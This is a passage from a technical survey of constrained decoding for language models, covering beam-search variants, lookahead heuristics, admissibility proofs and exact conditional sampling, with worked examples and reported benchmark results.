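Hokamp and Liu's search returns only texts that have reached the top row and produced the end token, so any text it returns contains all the required phrases. But it doesn't guarantee that any text will finish. A text ending in the end token must score high enough to take one of the k places, which may not happen before the length limit. The search closes rows whose texts no longer have room for the remaining required tokens. With a limit of ten tokens, four of them required, it closes the two lowest rows by step eight. However, that calculation leaves no room for the end token. If no text in the top row has ended by the limit, the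 published algorithm has nothing to return. A simple fix would be to reserve the last token for ending a text in the top row.

The first tests were in machine translation. Hokamp and Liu simulated a user who corrects a translation by supplying up to three missing words at a time. After three rounds, the BLEU score for English to German rose from 18.4 to 43.9. Part of that rise was automatic, because the supplied words came from the same human translation that BLEU uses for comparison. In a more realistic test, the search had to use technical terms from an automatically built glossary. The glossary terms added about 2 BLEU points for German and French and almost 14 for Portuguese, where the model's training data had little in common with the software texts in the test.

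### Why the grid puts easy words first

Prefixes containing different required words can share a row, where those with common words usually rank higher. Suppose a text must contain "sun" and "glacier", and each row keeps only one prefix. As the first word, "sun" has a probability of 0.2 and "glacier" 0.01, so the row for one placed word keeps "sun". If "glacier" then has a probability of 0.01, the pair has a probability of 0.002. Starting with "glacier" would have given the pair a probability of 0.005 if "sun" followed with a probability of 0.5. Constrained beam search keeps both openings because they lead to different states.

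Papay and Klinger correct for this by adding an estimate of the remaining cost, as A* does. Their estimate for a missing word is the negative logarithm of its average probability across the contexts seen so far. If those averages are 0.2 for "sun" and 0.002 for "glacier", the search scores the opening "sun" at 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004 and the opening "glacier" at 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, so it now keeps "glacier".

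This heuristic isn't admissible. After "sun", the true probability of "glacier" is 0.01, five times the average, so the heuristic underestimates it. Papay and Klinger accept this because beam search doesn't guarantee an optimal result anyway. The rows still force each text to make progress, so a bad estimate can make the output less probable but not invalid.

They compared the three methods on 1,000 sets of five random words with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The average negative log probability of a text was 58.40 with constrained beam search, 60.81 with the grid and 60.48 with the corrected grid. The gap of 2.41 between the first two means constrained beam search typically found texts about 11 times as probable as the grid did. However, it took 47 seconds per text, compared with about 22 for each version of the grid.

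The correction made more difference with everyday word sets and Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered the average cost by more than 1. But neither test included the required words in the prompt. In preliminary runs that did, the word averages shifted and the results became erratic. This is a serious limitation, since most users would put the required words in the prompt.

### One beam shared among the rows

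The grid still grows with the number of required tokens, and its size varies from sentence to sentence, which makes it hard to run efficiently on graphics processors. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, kept the grid's rows but divided a single beam of k places among them.

At each step, their method collects the k best extensions overall, the best extension of each prefix, and every extension that adds a required token. It groups these candidates into rows by the number of required tokens they contain, then divides the k beam slots about equally among the rows and gives any remainder to the top row. If a row has more slots than candidates, the extra slots go to the nearest rows that can use them. For instance, no prefix can contain three required tokens early in a sentence, so the slots for that row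 go to lower rows.

The table shows how many prefixes the model must process at each step when a beam has five places and every required word is one token.

| Method | Four required words | Ten required words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 5 | 5 |
| Constrained beam search | 80 | 5,120 |
| Grid beam search | 25 | 55 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 5 | 5 |

Dynamic beam allocation blocks the end token until a prefix contains every required token, so any finished text is valid. It keeps at least one prefix in the most advanced row, and the candidates always include an extension that adds another required token to that prefix. With C required tokens, some prefix therefore contains them all after C steps. As in the grid, though, that prefix may not end before the length limit, and then the method has no finished text to return.

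A prefix can also lose progress on a required phrase. If the phrase is "high-ranking member" and the model writes "high-ranking official", the method marks "high-ranking" as unplaced and moves the prefix back down. This lets the model use part of a phrase and still write the whole phrase later. Hokamp and Liu's search did not allow this, because a prefix that had started a phrase had to finish it.

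Post and Vilar tested the method on English-to-German translation, with required words chosen at random from the human translations. With three words per sentence and a beam of ten, the method took about 0.6 seconds per sentence, however many tokens the words contained. That was three times as long as unconstrained decoding took, because of the extra bookkeeping. The method scored 26.7 BLEU, compared with 25.6 for a grid that took about as long and 22.3 for decoding with no required words.

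A beam of five could still place more than ten required tokens, but translation quality fell. With four random words required, translations scored lower than those with no required words, even though the four words came from the correct answer. A small beam keeps too few alternatives to find a good order for the words.

### Rules with "and", "or" and "not"

Some rules allow a choice of words or forbid certain words. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020) introduced a beam search for rules that combine phrases with "and", "or" and "not", and found that it improved output on four text-generation tasks. Each rule is a list of clauses that must all hold, such as "contains 'snow' or 'sleet'" and "does not contain 'sun'".

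The search first prunes prefixes that have permanently broken a clause, as "summer sun" has here. It also drops prefixes that rank too low in probability or in the number of clauses met. It then groups the rest by which clauses they have permanently met, and fills the beam with strong candidates from different groups. A prefix that is partway through a required phrase gets a bonus.

Grouping prefixes by which clauses they have met, instead of how many, reduces the bias towards easy words. Papay and Klinger note that the NeuroLogic work had already mentioned this bias in the grid. The beam stays the same size, so the number of model calls doesn't grow with the rule.

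The resulting guarantee is weaker. With ten required words, an ordinary beam has no room for most of the groups. The search never checks whether enough tokens remain to meet the rule, and the probability cut-off may remove the only prefix on course to meet it. The search can therefore reach its token limit with clauses still unmet, so a user who needs a hard rule has to test the output and discard it if it fails.

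### Distance to acceptance in ABS

ABS, the 2025 decoder that Collura and colleagues extended to nested grammars with SWYB, works with any rule that a deterministic finite automaton can express. It blocks tokens with an exact budget check, as Asadulaev's mask does. It then adjusts the scores of the remaining tokens and keeps the k best prefixes, without reserving places for particular rows or groups.

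Blocking alone can leave a required word until the last possible position, as in "summer sun snow". ABS therefore also raises the scores of tokens that bring the text closer to acceptance, by larger amounts as the remaining budget shrinks.

The formula in SWYB shows how such a push works. Let d be the distance to acceptance after a token and r the number of tokens that would remain. The strength of the push is

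α = α_min + (1 − α_min) × min(1, d/r)

and the token's new score is (1 − α) × its own score + α × the best score. The scores are logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose α_min is 0.25 and "snow" scores 6 below the best token, which makes it about 400 times less likely. After "snow", only the end token is needed, so d = 1.

| Tokens left after "snow" | Strength of push | Remaining gap in score | "Snow" is less likely than the best token by |
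|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.325 | 4.05 | 57 times |
| 2 | 0.625 | 2.25 | 9.5 times |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no difference |

A model that finds a natural place for "snow" early on can use it there, before the budget check forces the word in.

ABS also avoids deadlocks, where every token is blocked and the search can't continue. Its distances are exact, so a prefix that needs d more tokens always has an extension that needs d − 1. If the prefix fits the budget now, that extension fits after the next step. When fewer than k extensions fit, ABS fills the spare places in the beam with copies. By induction, every prefix in the beam can still finish in time, and every text in the beam is valid when the budget runs out. This requires only that the start state's distance is within the budget, since otherwise no valid text fits.

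This guarantee is stronger than that of the earlier beam searches, which keep some prefixes that may never finish. It also requires no minimum beam size.

One test of ABS used images instead of text. A small classifier labelled sequences of clothing images that followed outfit rules, such as never combining sandals with sneakers. It labelled 64.1% of the sequences without a mistake on its own, and 80.7% with ABS and a beam of ten. The correct labels always obeyed the rules, so excluding label sequences that broke them removed many of the classifier's errors.

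Another test required sentences that contained given words in a given order. Llama 8B with ABS and a beam of 64 scored 100% for meeting the rule. Four OpenAI models, which received the rule only in their prompts, scored 64.5% (GPT-3.5), 73.9% (GPT-4o), 83.3% (GPT-4) and 99.8% (o1). ABS led slightly on two measures of text quality and trailed on the other two. All of these models are now old, and even o1 came close to a perfect score without a special decoder, so the result is better evidence for the guarantee than for any large practical advantage on a rule this simple.

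ABS also met every rule in tests on filling gaps in text. It runs more slowly with a wider beam. With a small GPT-2 model and a limit of 32 tokens, it took 0.74 seconds per output at a beam width of 4 and 9.45 seconds at a width of 128.

### The least that a beam must keep

As in the proof for SWYB, a beam search needs only one candidate that can finish, provided the decoder has a valid completion of that candidate that fits the remaining budget, always considers the completion's next token, and never discards the last candidate with such a completion.

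The decoder has to know how a candidate can be completed. Otherwise, it cannot distinguish that candidate from a dead end and may drop it from the beam. In the grid and in dynamic beam allocation, the known completion is the list of required tokens not yet placed. This list lacks only the end token, which is why both methods can place every required word and still return nothing. In ABS, the known completion is the shortest path through the automaton.

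This minimum guarantees a valid text but not a probable one. On the snow tree, ABS with a beam of one and no push would return "summer snow", just as a greedy decoder with an exact prefix check does.

A larger beam helps in this case, but no fixed size is always enough. For example, a model might have 100 possible first words that are each slightly more likely than "winter". "Snow" is certain to follow "winter" but has a one-in-a-million chance of following each of the others. A beam of 100 keeps the other 100 words and discards "winter". It still returns a valid two-word text, but one about a million times less probable than the best.

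Beam search also cannot return most valid texts. When it discards a prefix, it discards every text that begins with that prefix, and it ends with at most k texts. The search is complete in the sense that it returns a valid text whenever one that fits the budget is known at the start. But running it again with the same settings gives the same few texts, even if many others also meet the rule.

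## Guiding generation with lookahead

In a text that must contain "snow", a beam search discards "winter" in favor of "summer" because it scores a prefix only on the words already written. A decoder with lookahead also estimates what each prefix is likely to lead to and adds that estimate to the score, as A* does with its heuristic. _NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding_ adds such an estimate to the beam search of _NeuroLogic Decoding_ and illustrates the idea with the same example.

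### The scoring formula

The decoder scores each candidate prefix as

score = ln p + λ₁m + λ₂ ln q

where p is the probability of the prefix, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the user chooses. The middle term is a bonus for being partway through a required phrase, and m is the fraction of the phrase written so far. If the rule requires "apple tree" and the text ends in "apple", m is 1/2. The older decoder already used these two terms. The new part is q, an estimate of the probability that a missing phrase will appear soon. The decoder calculates it in three steps:

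1. Extend the prefix by a few tokens. This extension is the lookahead.
2. At each position in the lookahead, find the probability that the model would write a missing phrase there, given everything before that position.
3. Take the highest of these probabilities, across all positions and all missing phrases.

The lookahead doesn't have to contain the phrase. After "summer", the most likely next word is "sun", but the model gives "snow" a probability of 0.05, so q is 0.05. After "winter", q is 0.7.

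Reversing the signs turns the score into a cost, so the better prefix is the one with the lower cost. The table gives the results for the snow tree, where m is zero because "snow" is a single token.

| Weight λ₂ | "summer" | "winter" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.511 | 0.916 | summer |
| 0.1 | 0.810 | 0.952 | summer |
| 0.2 | 1.110 | 0.988 | winter |
| 1 | 3.507 | 1.273 | winter |

"Winter" ranks first once λ₂ exceeds ln(0.6/0.4) ÷ ln(0.7/0.05), or about 0.15. A search with a beam of one then produces "winter snow".

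The threshold depends on the tree. If "summer" had a probability of 0.9 and "winter" 0.1, "winter snow" would still be the most likely valid text, at 0.07 against 0.045, but λ₂ would have to exceed 0.83 for "winter" to score higher. A weight that works well on one set of texts can therefore be too small for another.

### Four kinds of lookahead

The decoder can produce the lookahead in four ways:

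- A greedy lookahead takes the model's most likely token at each step.
- A soft lookahead feeds the model a weighted average of many tokens at each step instead of a single token. A temperature setting controls the mixture, from nearly greedy to an equal blend of the whole vocabulary.
- A beam lookahead runs a short beam search and keeps several continuations.
- A sampling lookahead draws several continuations at random.

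When there are several continuations, the decoder uses the one with the best estimate.

On a validation set for one of the tasks, greedy lookahead helped most at about five to seven steps. Longer lookaheads did worse, which the developers attribute to the difficulty of approximating the distant future. A greedy continuation is only one of many possible futures, and the further it runs, the less it represents the others. Widening the beam in beam lookahead helped up to a width of 11. The soft version was only slightly better than the greedy one, even with a well-chosen temperature. Greedy lookahead was the fastest and performed about as well as the beam and sampling versions.

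### Testing the estimate for admissibility

Expressed as a cost, the new term is h = −λ₂ ln q. It isn't always admissible, as the snow tree shows. At the empty prefix, the lowest-cost valid completion is "winter snow", with a cost of 1.273. A greedy lookahead produces "summer sun" instead. Along that path, "snow" is an option only at the second position, with a probability of 0.05, so with λ₂ = 1 the estimate is 2.996. An overestimate like this could cause even a full A* search to miss the best text.

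The estimate can also be too low. If a sampled lookahead from the empty prefix of the snow tree starts with "winter", q is 0.7 and h is only 0.357, because the formula leaves out the probability of writing "winter" itself. The same prefix can therefore get an estimate of 2.996 or 0.357 depending on a random draw, while the true value is 1.273. When several phrases are missing, the formula uses only the most likely one. If "sun" has a probability of 0.2 and "glacier" 0.01, it uses only the probability of "sun", even though "glacier" is harder to satisfy.

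Cutting the lookahead short has a similar effect in a second version of the method, which has no rule and uses the cost of the lookahead as the heuristic. If a text needs twenty more tokens and the lookahead covers five, the estimate omits the cost of the other fifteen. With a rule, a short lookahead can instead make the estimate too high, because it may stop before the position where the required word would fit.

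The greedy estimate can be above or below the true cost, depending on the weight λ₂. At the empty prefix of the snow tree, any λ₂ up to 0.425 keeps the estimate at or below the true cost, but no fixed positive weight does this for every tree. Even with λ₂ = 0.1, the estimate would be too high if "snow" followed "summer" less than about three times in a million.

Even an admissible estimate would not make this decoder optimal, because it prunes its beam. The paper accurately describes the method as only "A*-like".

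The decoder doesn't guarantee validity either. *NeuroLogic Decoding* replaces the hard rule with a large penalty for each unmet clause, and at the end it returns the best-scoring text among those that meet the most clauses. If no text in the beam meets them all, it returns one that breaks the rule.

### Results on four tasks

The developers tested the decoder on four tasks with required words. CommonGen gives a model a few everyday words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and asks for a sentence that uses them all in any grammatical form. In the table-to-text task, a model trained on 0.1% of the available examples turns a table of facts into prose. The question task asks for a question that contains given keywords. The translation task requires terms from a European Union terminology database. The table below gives the percentage of required words, facts or terms that appeared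 in the outputs with greedy lookahead.

| Task | No constraint | Older constrained methods | NeuroLogic | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen | 82.2% | 97.4–97.6% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Table-to-text | 73.6% | 91.6–94.1% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Questions | not tested | 18.3–92.7% | 90.6% | 100.0% |
| Translation terms | 76.3% | 82.0–94.5% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Lookahead helped most where the model had little or no training for the task. On CommonGen, with a version of GPT-2 trained on the task, the gain was 0.1 points, or about six words out of roughly 6,000. In translation, lookahead helped more on sentences with two or more required terms, raising the rate from 93.7% to 96.5%, but there were only 36 such sentences. With a stronger translation model, the overall rate rose only from 97.1% to 97.2%.

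Sentence quality improved more clearly. On CommonGen, lookahead raised the BLEU score from 26.7 to 28.2 with the model trained on the task and from 24.7 to 28.6 with the model that had no such training. Human raters scored the second model's sentences 2.70 out of 3 with lookahead and 2.50 without it. For the words "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", grid beam search produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape." Decoding with lookahead produced "A dog running with a ball in its mouth."

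The method is slow. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) report that on one graphics processor it took 9 to 11 seconds per CommonGen sentence with a model trained on the task, and 8 to 10 minutes with one that was not.

### The missing words on CommonGen

The CommonGen score, called coverage, is averaged over words, whereas a hard rule applies to whole texts. If each failing sentence lacks one of its four required words, a coverage of 97.8% means that about 9% of sentences break the rule.

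Part of that shortfall may come from how the test counts words. The decoder works from a list of grammatical forms for each required word, such as "catch", "catches" and "caught". The test instead reduces every output word to its dictionary form and looks for the required word there. The results can differ if, for example, the decoder accepts "left" as a form of "leave" but the test treats it as an adjective and counts "leave" as missing.

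The older methods' coverage may also have been miscounted. Constrained beam search returns only texts that its automaton has accepted, so its coverage should be 100%, but it scored 97.6%. Either the version in this comparison sometimes returned text that its automaton had not accepted, or the test missed words that were there.

Other results suggest that the search or the model limits coverage. *NeuroLogic Decoding* scored between 97.3% and 98.7% with six different trained models under the same test, so the test does not cap scores at 97.8%. Zhang, Dang and colleagues' decoder reached 100% coverage with GPT-2, although they may have matched words differently.

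They also reran the older decoders and counted whole sentences. NeuroLogic met the full rule in 93.9% of cases without lookahead and 97.9% with it. The 97.9% figure and the original coverage of 97.8% cannot describe the same outputs under the same matching rule. A sentence that meets the full rule has 100% coverage, so average coverage can never be lower than the share of fully successful sentences. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports 98.8% constraint satisfaction for the lookahead decoder. The papers do not show how much of the shortfall comes from the search. To find out, someone would have to check whether each word counted as missing in the failed outputs was really missing.

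### Why 100% on a test is not a proof

The scores of 100.0% on table-to-text and questions describe only the outputs tested, and nothing in the decoder's formula prevents it from returning an invalid text. A decoder that fails three times in a thousand would still pass a test of 1,000 independent outputs about 5% of the time. Harder rules or a different model could also raise the failure rate. The same decoder missed 4.2% of the translation terms, and switching it from greedy to beam lookahead lowered its table-to-text score to 99.9%.

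Zhang, Dang and colleagues report 100% for a different reason. Their decoder multiplies each token's probability by an estimate of the chance that the text will go on to meet the rule. That estimate is exactly zero when no valid completion exists, so the decoder never selects a token that leads to a dead end. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves that a similar decoder's output is valid even if the nonzero estimates are inaccurate, as long as some token always keeps a positive probability.

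A lookahead decoder could get the same protection by using a separate prefix check to determine which tokens are allowed and the lookahead to rank them. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025) describes this division for repairing broken code. A language model ranks the possible repairs, but only among prefixes that can still become valid.

### Cheaper lookahead with a draft model

Most of the computation in lookahead goes to tokens that the decoder generates and then discards. If it considers five candidates for each token and looks ten tokens past each one, it generates fifty extra tokens for every token it keeps. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation with speculative decoding. A small draft model writes several tokens quickly, and the large target model checks them all in a single pass, which is much faster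 than writing them one at a time.

Their decoder also needs a reward function, which scores how well a text meets the requirement. For CommonGen the reward is the share of required words present, so two words out of five give 0.4. The decoder then repeats this procedure:

1. The draft model writes a short continuation.
2. The target model accepts the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from its own top choice.
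3. If the target accepted enough of the draft and the accepted text has a high enough reward, the decoder keeps it and returns to step 1.
4. If the target accepted too little, it writes the next token or two itself. The draft model looks ahead from there, and the decoder keeps the new tokens if the reward is now high enough.
5. If step 4 fails, or if the target accepted the draft but the reward was too low, the decoder takes the target's top few choices for the next token. The draft model looks ahead from each, and the decoder writes the token with the highest reward.

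The table shows how often outputs met the full requirement on 1,000 CommonGen word sets and on 2,000 conversations in which a user tries to get a harmful reply. Ranges cover draft models of different sizes, and speed-up is relative to full lookahead.

| Task and target model | Greedy decoding | Full lookahead | Speculative lookahead | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen, OPT-13B | 60.8% | 93.1% | 79.8–81.7% | 4.5–5.5× |
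| CommonGen, Bloomz-7.1B | 88.3% | 96.4% | 92.1–92.5% | 3.5× |
| CommonGen, Qwen1.5-7B | 85.7% | 96.2% | 93.0–93.7% | 3.0× |
| Harmless replies, OPT-13B | 80.3% | 91.8% | 85.7–87.9% | 8.9–12.2× |
| Harmless replies, Bloomz-7.1B | 72.1% | 87.6% | 82.2% | 3.2–3.4× |
| Harmless replies, Qwen1.5-7B | 91.8% | 97.2% | 95.6–95.7% | 5.4–6.3× |

Nakshatri and colleagues report a speed-up of 2.2 to 12.15 times in their abstract, but the lowest figure for the method itself is 2.96. The 2.2 is for a simpler variant, in which the draft model writes the lookaheads for every candidate and the target model doesn't check them. The researchers calculated all these figures from the number of model calls and the relative speed of the models, so real running times could differ.

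Speculative lookahead beat greedy decoding by up to 20.9 percentage points on CommonGen and 10.1 on harmless replies. It scored 2.5 to 13.3 points below full lookahead on CommonGen and 1.5 to 6.1 points below it on harmless replies. The abstract describes this as no significant reduction in performance. That fits the Qwen results but understates the loss for OPT, where the share of failed word sets rose from 7% to about 19%. Even full lookahead failed on at least 3.6% of the word sets. Like the method of Tu and colleagues, these decoders make violations less likely but don't rule them out.

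### Learning a heuristic that rarely overestimates

A neural network could learn to estimate the remaining cost directly, without hand-written lookaheads. Ordinary training penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so the learned heuristic would not be admissible. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) tried to correct this for the Rubik's Cube in "Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*".

The method starts from tables that give exact distances for a simplified puzzle. One table covers only the eight corner pieces of a Rubik's Cube, which have about 88 million possible positions. Solving the corners never takes more moves than solving the whole cube, so the distances in this table are admissible for the full puzzle. The aim is to compress each table into a small network without introducing overestimates.

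The network gives a probability p_k to each possible distance k. If the true distance is d, the training loss for that position is

−ln( Σ (k/d)^β × p_k ) − η ln p_d

where the sum covers only distances up to d. Probability on a distance above d adds nothing to the sum, so an overestimate always raises the loss. Probability on a lower distance counts for less the further it falls below d, which discourages the network from simply answering zero. The last term, with a small weight η, favours the exact answer.

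For the corner table, the new loss reduced the share of overestimated positions from 2 in 1,000 with an ordinary loss to 3 in 10 million. The network's average estimate matched the full table's 8.76 moves, although it used 1.89 megabytes instead of 44. A conventionally compressed table of the same size averaged 6.84. On three other tables, the new loss left between 3 and 90 overestimates per million positions.

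The corner heuristic overestimates 3 in 10 million positions, or about 26 out of 88 million, although Futuhi and Sturtevant call it fully admissible. A list of exceptions could correct these errors, because the original table contains the right answer for every position.

They also prove a bound on the loss from overestimates that depends only on the largest overestimate along the best path. Applying the bound still requires a limit on that overestimate, which is hard to establish when the exact costs are unknown.

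Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, tried to avoid using exact distances. The method trains a network on small puzzles, measures its largest apparent overestimate on a set of scrambled positions, and subtracts that amount from every later estimate. Sahay observed no overestimates in the tests, and the heuristic cut the number of expanded positions by up to 83%. Proving that the heuristic never overestimates would require the largest error over all positions, which Sahay says is intractable to compute for complex puzzles.

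The correction has another weakness, because it measures errors against the number of scrambling moves. A cube scrambled with ten moves may be only six moves from solved, so an estimate of nine would look safe although it is three too high. The subtraction can therefore be too small even for the positions that Sahay used to set it.

### Proving a heuristic admissible

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the measurement with a proof. The system looks for the shortest plan for planning problems such as moving a lift between floors. For each type of problem, an AI coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic and a Lean proof that the heuristic is admissible.

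The proof has to show that the heuristic is zero at every goal and that it is consistent, meaning that no action lowers the estimate by more than the action's cost. Together these make the heuristic admissible, because the estimate must fall to zero by the end of a plan and can't fall by more than the plan's total cost. Consistency is much easier to prove than admissibility because it concerns single actions rather than every possible plan.

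In the lift problem, the heuristic is

2 × passengers waiting + passengers in the lift + other floors the lift must visit

Each waiting passenger has to board and leave, and each passenger in the lift has to leave. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger on floor 2 wants to go to floor 3. The heuristic is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, counting two actions for the waiting passenger, none for passengers in the lift, and two moves to reach floors 2 and 3. The shortest plan also has four actions: move, board, move, leave. No action lowers the total by more than one, because a move reaches only one new floor and boarding or leaving completes only one passenger action.

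A heuristic that always returns zero would also pass the proof, so the system accepts a new heuristic only if it competes well with Scorpion, a leading planner, on training problems. The agent succeeded for all 13 types of problem that Pereira and colleagues tried, at an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 each. With these heuristics, the planner solved 348 of 1,170 test problems, while Scorpion solved 272.

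Each proof relies on assumptions about the problem, such as that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. The planner checks these assumptions before it starts, and it rejected three test problems that failed the check. The proofs also assume that every action costs 1.

### What blocks the same proof for text

That last assumption does not hold for the likelihood of a text. The cost of a token depends on its probability, which a large neural network computes from the prefix. Proving that a heuristic is consistent requires showing that, after every possible prefix, each step costs at least as much as it lowers the heuristic. This requires an upper limit on the probability the network can give a token.

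Such a limit is likely to be close to 1, because a model may be almost certain that the next word is "snow" after a text that has repeated "snow" fifty times. If someone proved that no required word ever has a probability above 0.9, each missing word would add at least 0.105 to the remaining cost, and four would add at least 0.42. That heuristic would be admissible and consistent, but it would give very little guidance in a search for a sentence whose total cost might be 30.

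The tables for the Rubik's Cube have no easy counterpart for text either. They treat many positions of the full puzzle as one. For text, a program could group all prefixes that end in the same word and assign each step the lowest cost it has anywhere in the group. The resulting heuristic would be admissible, but finding those lowest costs would mean examining every prefix in the group. Testing can only expose errors. If a heuristic estimates a remaining cost of 5, finding a valid completion that costs 4 shows that it overestimated, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

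The proof technique does work when each token counts as one step, as in a token budget. If each required word is a single token, the number of missing words is an admissible and consistent estimate of the tokens still needed, because one token can supply at most one missing word. The argument is the same as for the lift, and it holds for any language model because it depends only on the rule. But the estimate favours the shortest valid text, and it is the same for "summer" and "winter" because each is one word away from "snow".

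## Meeting the rule without distorting the model's probabilities

The model's probabilities distinguish "summer" from "winter", which a count of the missing words can't do. The model gives "winter snow" a much higher probability, but a sampler with an exact token mask chooses "summer" more often, because the mask leaves the first-word probabilities at 0.6 for "summer" and 0.4 for "winter".

The conditional distribution is the model's distribution restricted to valid texts and rescaled to sum to one, which preserves their relative probabilities. The two valid texts have a total probability of 0.03 + 0.28 = 0.31, so the conditional probability of "summer snow" is 0.03/0.31, or 9.7%.

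| Text | Model alone | With a token mask | Conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| summer snow | 3% | 60% | 9.7% |
| winter snow | 28% | 40% | 90.3% |
| the two invalid texts | 69% | 0% | 0% |

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, treat the conditional distribution as the ideal target for two reasons. It preserves the relative probabilities of valid sentences, so one that was 100 times as likely as another stays 100 times as likely. Among all distributions that contain only valid texts, it also changes the model least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of ln(p/q) over texts drawn from the new distribution p, where q is the model, and it is zero only when the two are identical. On the snow tree, the conditional distribution's divergence is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, compared with 1.94 for the masked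 sampler.

Masking distorts the model's probabilities because it checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely one is. Kim and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids the word "malaria". The conditional distribution lowers the probability of openings such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", because they often lead to the forbidden word. A mask changes no probabilities until the word is about to appear.

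The distortion can arise even when the model gives every token the same probability. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a model writes three random binary digits and the rule requires exactly one 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should each appear a third of the time. With a mask, the first digit is 1 half the time, and the only valid string is then 100. So 100 appears half the time, and 001 and 010 appear a quarter of the time each. A mask avoids this distortion only when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid text.

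### The distortion in real models

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem using Mixtral, a 2023 model. They prompted it for a string of binary digits ending in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. They then added a mask for a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string that starts with 1. Eight of those strings end in 1, so an output could satisfy both the prompt and the grammar, but only 30% of the masked outputs ended in 1.

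The cause is the same as on the snow tree. The model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a first 0 the mask allows only the string 00000. In the paper's illustration, the model gives 00000 a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, yet a masked sampler produces it about half the time.

Masking can also degrade ordinary prose. When a sentence had to end with "in the park", the mask-based tool Guidance produced garbled text about something "heavily secured" and added the phrase at the end. Ctrl-G, a decoder that Zhang, Kung and colleagues designed to follow the conditional distribution more closely, wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

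### The exact correction

Let c(x) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the prefix x, produces a text that meets the rule. On the snow tree, c is 0.05 after "summer", 0.7 after "winter" and 0.31 at the empty prefix. Park and colleagues call this quantity expected future grammaticality.

The probability that the next token is w and that the text goes on to meet the rule is p(w | x) × c(xw), where xw is the prefix x followed by w. Adding this up over every possible token gives c(x). Dividing by that total gives the exact next-token probability:

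p(w | x, rule) = p(w | x) × c(xw) / c(x)

For "summer" this is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.31, or 9.7%, as it should be.

Sampling with this formula produces the conditional distribution exactly. The probability of sampling a whole text is the product of the formula over its steps. In that product, the c in each step's numerator cancels the c in the next step's denominator, leaving the model's probability of the text times c for the finished text, divided by c at the empty prefix. A finished text has c = 1 if it is valid and c = 0 if it isn't, and c at the empty prefix is the total probability of all valid texts, so each valid text gets its original probability divided by that total.

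An exact token mask uses the same formula but rounds every positive c up to 1.

### The same probability as a heuristic

The exact correction also gives A* a heuristic, with no overestimates:

h(x) = −ln c(x)

The heuristic h(x) is admissible because it never exceeds the true remaining cost, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the single best valid completion. The total probability of all valid completions, c(x), includes the best one, so it is at least as large as that completion's probability, and a larger probability means a lower cost. If no valid completion exists, both h(x) and the true remaining cost are infinite.

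Consistency follows from the sum behind the correction. Since c(x) adds up p(w | x) × c(xw) over all tokens, it is at least as large as any one of those terms. Taking negative logarithms gives

h(x) ≤ −ln p(w | x) + h(xw)

which is the definition of a consistent heuristic, because −ln p(w | x) is the cost of the step. At a finished valid text, c is 1 and h is 0.

On the snow tree, h is 1.171 at the empty prefix, just below the true cost of 1.273. It equals the true cost at "summer" and "winter", because each has only one valid completion. A* therefore expands "winter" and returns "winter snow" without expanding "summer".

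With this heuristic, f = g + h is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all valid texts that begin with the prefix. That total is 0.03 for "summer" and 0.28 for "winter". A* expands the prefix with the larger total first, whereas an exact sampler chooses each prefix with probability proportional to its total.

The heuristic is much weaker when the probability is spread over many valid completions. If a prefix has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely completions, all valid, then c is 1 and h is 0, but the true value, the negative log probability of the best completion, is 69.3. Knowing c exactly would make sampling easy, but finding the most probable text could still require a very large search.

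An approximation of c keeps the heuristic admissible as long as it never falls below the probability of the best valid completion. An estimate that is never below c always meets this condition, but one that is too low may not. If an estimator gives "winter" a 0.1 chance of meeting the rule instead of 0.7, h is 2.303, far above the true cost of 0.357. Consistency can fail too, because separate estimates for a prefix and its extensions need not obey the sum.

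### Learning the correction from earlier samples

Park and colleagues designed a sampler, ASAp, whose estimates of c are never too low. It first estimates c as 1 for every prefix that can be completed, as masking implicitly does, then lowers its estimates as it measures how much probability the mask removes.

Suppose the first sample on the snow tree is "summer snow". Only 0.05 of the probability after "summer" was usable, so the sampler lowers its estimate there from 1 to 0.05. The weights for the next sample are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for "summer" and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for "winter", which gives "summer" a 7% chance. Once the sampler has also drawn "winter snow", it lowers the estimate for "winter" to 0.7. From then on, its samples follow the conditional distribution exactly.

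Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values, and that they converge to the true values as the number of samples grows, provided the model gives vanishing probability to very long texts. By the argument above, minus the logarithm of an ASAp estimate is an admissible heuristic at every stage. It is also consistent, because each revised estimate is a sum over the possible next tokens.

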